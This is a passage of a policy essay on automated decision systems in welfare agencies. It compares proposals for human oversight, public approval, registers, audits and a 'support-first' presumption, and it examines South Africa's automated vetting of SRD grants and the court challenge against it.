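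If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also test how well they do so. Green suggests running low-stakes experiments with members of the public first, then testing the staff who would use the system, and monitoring them after the launch. He found no existing policy that required such tests before deployment. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, the AI Act will require them to assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their plans for human oversight, but they will not have to show that the oversight works.

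In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the agency can proceed. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, under which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it has responded.

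A testing requirement could have exposed the flaw in Michigan's system, because no experiment would have shown that software could infer intent from a missing reply. But the agency that wants the software would also write the report. Robodebt's sponsors left legal doubts out of their cabinet proposal, and they could have left them out of a public report too. This stage would not be much of an obstacle unless an independent body checked the evidence.

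Voters and politicians may not be more careful either. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher enforcement before the childcare benefits scandal, and they might well have approved the tax authority's risk model if they had voted on it just after the Bulgarian fraud came to light. A power of approval would have mattered in Amsterdam, though, where the Participation Council advised against Smart Check but could not stop it. Green admits that getting the public properly involved is still an open problem. Publishing the report would at least show who had approved the system and on what evidence, which would make it harder to blame a caseworker later.

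Green would apply the process only above some threshold of importance. Carney's objection to lighter rules for "low-risk" systems applies to that threshold too.

### What benefits agencies would have to provide

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban have more faith in human oversight, partly because they mean something broader by it. Green uses the term for a person's judgement about one output at the moment the algorithm produces it. They include decisions about whether to buy the system and when to switch it off, and want staff, benefit recipients and their advocates to take part at each stage:

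1. Before choosing any software, the agency asks how the programme works now and how recipients want it to work.
2. It defines the problem and considers whether AI is a suitable solution.
3. It involves the same people in deciding what to ask of suppliers.
4. It tests the system and trains staff while the supplier is building it.
5. It consults again once the product is finished but before giving final approval.
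6. It monitors the system in use, publishes regular reports and reconsiders whether to keep it.

They think notice-and-comment comes too late, because an agency publishes its proposal only after settling its plans. The standard 30 days for comments may also be too short to examine a system that took years to build. They prefer a standing body that recipients can join, with the power to approve or reject systems or at least to obtain information from agencies and contractors. Members would receive payment that did not count against their benefits.

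For individual decisions, they recommend showing caseworkers the original data as well as the software's interpretation. They cite an experiment in which wrong advice influenced people less if they made their own judgement before seeing it. Caseworkers would need enough time for each case, and managers should investigate if the number of overrides suddenly drops. If the software keeps underestimating the needs of people with cerebral palsy, senior staff should correct the software instead of expecting caseworkers to fix each result.

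Their most forceful suggestion is that an agency that falls behind on its reviews should consider presuming that claimants qualify. The agency would then bear the cost of having too few reviewers, which would give it a reason to hire more. It might also pay some people who do not qualify, so it would need a fair way to deal with overpayments it had caused.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that little research exists on what oversight should look like in benefits agencies or what training staff need. The conditions they list are sensible, but nobody has tested them as a whole. They also cite Green to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, which is close to the opposite of what he argues, although elsewhere they accurately describe the limits he identifies.

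The two works disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Both call for asking whether to use an algorithm at all and for involving the public before an agency commits to one. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also say that the cost of proper oversight will probably offset some of the hoped-for efficiency savings. An agency that buys software mainly to cut staff is therefore unlikely to provide that oversight voluntarily.

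### Registers, court disclosure and audits

Public registers of algorithms are the cheapest of the other institutional tools. The Dutch register describes to outsiders how Smart Check selected people, whereas American researchers have had to file records requests to find out which programmes use algorithms. But agencies usually write their own register entries. People from one Dutch city examined its welfare eligibility tool and identified hazards that the city's entry did not reveal.

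Register entries can also go out of date. An entry written after the pilot of HMRC's child benefit scheme would have mentioned a payroll check that staff dropped before the national rollout. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want registers to explain why an agency chose each system, which factors the system uses, how well it performs and what its known faults are. Such entries would be much more useful, especially if agencies had to update them before changing a system. There is little evidence that a register alone has stopped a harmful system.

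Litigation that gives claimants access to code and records has been better at finding faults. It revealed that Arkansas's software did not account for diabetes and that Idaho had discarded data when calculating budgets, neither of which claimants could have found by themselves. But most people have no lawyer, let alone an expert who can examine a statistical model. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that hearing officers often defer to the software or have no other criteria left to apply. Giving independent researchers the same access before anyone sues would reveal such faults earlier.

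Auditors can investigate without waiting for a claimant to sue. Britain's National Audit Office established how HMRC had dropped its safeguard, and Poland's audit office found that job-centre profiling was ineffective and could discriminate, but both reported after the systems were in use. Auditors can also push an agency to accuse claimants too readily, as in Michigan, where they thought staff were too hesitant. An audit protects claimants only if it counts wrongful accusations and denials as well as overpayments, and if someone can make the agency act on the findings. The monitoring body that Australia's Royal Commission proposed could do this, but only if it had the power to do more than make recommendations.

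### Gilman's case against presuming fraud

Gilman thinks the deeper problem is what agencies assume about claimants. American politicians spent decades warning about welfare fraud with little evidence. She argues that before the pandemic, most of what agencies called fraud was either honest mistakes under complicated rules or theft by people other than claimants, such as caseworkers. Agencies then used fraud-detection software to apply the same suspicion to far more people. She wants to replace this "fraud-first" presumption with a "support-first" one.

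The US government estimated that unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. Gilman attributes this mainly to organised criminals using stolen identities. Better identity checks would address that problem more directly than searching for inconsistencies in ordinary people's earnings, but they can still harm honest claimants, as Michigan's payment freezes did in 2020.

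Existing American law gives limited protection. A hearing covers one person's case, often years before or after anyone understands the fault in the system. Discrimination law generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an algorithm. Constitutional rights to a fair process bind only governments, but private companies increasingly run the checks. Gilman therefore wants rules for the systems as well as rights for the people accused.

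Her argument can be put as a question about when to stop a payment. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss from continuing to pay a wrong claim, and *H* the harm from stopping a correct one. Stopping the payment does less expected damage than continuing it only if

$$p>\frac{H}{H+L}$$

An agency that ignores the harm to claimants sets *H* at zero, so any suspicion is enough to justify stopping payments. If cutting off an eligible family is three times as bad as overpaying an ineligible one, the agency should be at least 75% sure that a family is ineligible before it stops paying. About 39% of the people whose child benefit HMRC suspended in 2025 were ineligible. At that rate, suspending them all before asking questions made sense only if wrongly cutting someone off was less than about two-thirds as bad as wrongly paying someone.

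Gilman's article also repeats the misleading 93% error rate for Michigan's fraud accusations, but her argument does not depend on it.

A presumption in favour of claimants would still have little effect unless it changed budgets and targets. According to Gilman, the Trump administration used a large fraud case in Minnesota to justify freezing childcare and welfare funds in other Democratic-led states that had no connection to the case. Under that kind of political pressure, an agency may fear one publicised fraud more than thousands of wrongful denials.

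### South Africa's automated grant vetting

In South Africa, a spending limit shaped the rules that software applied to grant applications. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for people with almost no other support, now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes regulations introduced in April 2022 that required people to apply online. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases its decision was final.

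The bank check could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative, whereas an official could have asked what the deposit was for. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in the opinion piece *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review, such checks misread how people with informal livelihoods get by.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated 18.3 million people were in the target group. The software cannot have caused the whole fall, because the government also set a very low income limit. By July 2026 the number of approved recipients had risen to about nine million.

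The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled for them. He found the online-only process irrational and the bank and database checks unlawful, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). He also found that the authorities had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to exclude eligible people. He ordered a plan to raise the grant and its income limit over time.

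Human review alone could have achieved only limited improvements, because the regulations capped total payments at the amount the Treasury had allocated. If officials had correctly approved millions more people, the money would have run out. South Africa's general ban on solely automated decisions, mostly in effect since 2020, did not prevent the 2022 regulations. The campaigners won with arguments about constitutional rights, including the rights to equality and social security.

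Appeals within the system seem to have helped very few people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the case, but if a third of the rejections that people appealed were wrong, reversing 1% of them would correct only about 3% of the mistakes. *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (SABC News, 2026) reports the campaigners' estimate that 14% of eligible people lack internet access, which kept some from applying. They also estimate that 10% to 15% of approved recipients go unpaid each month, which would be between 900,000 and 1.35 million of the nine million approved.

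The government's appeal reached the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned that complying with the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. Paying the current grant to all 18.3 million people in the original target group would cost about R81 billion a year, so much of the Treasury's figure must come from raising the grant or widening eligibility. Repairing the checks would cost less than carrying out the whole ruling, but far more than the government spends now.

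The judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment and do not appear to have ruled by early December. The government appealed instead of carrying out the High Court's order, so applicants are still waiting for the changes nearly two years after the campaigners won.
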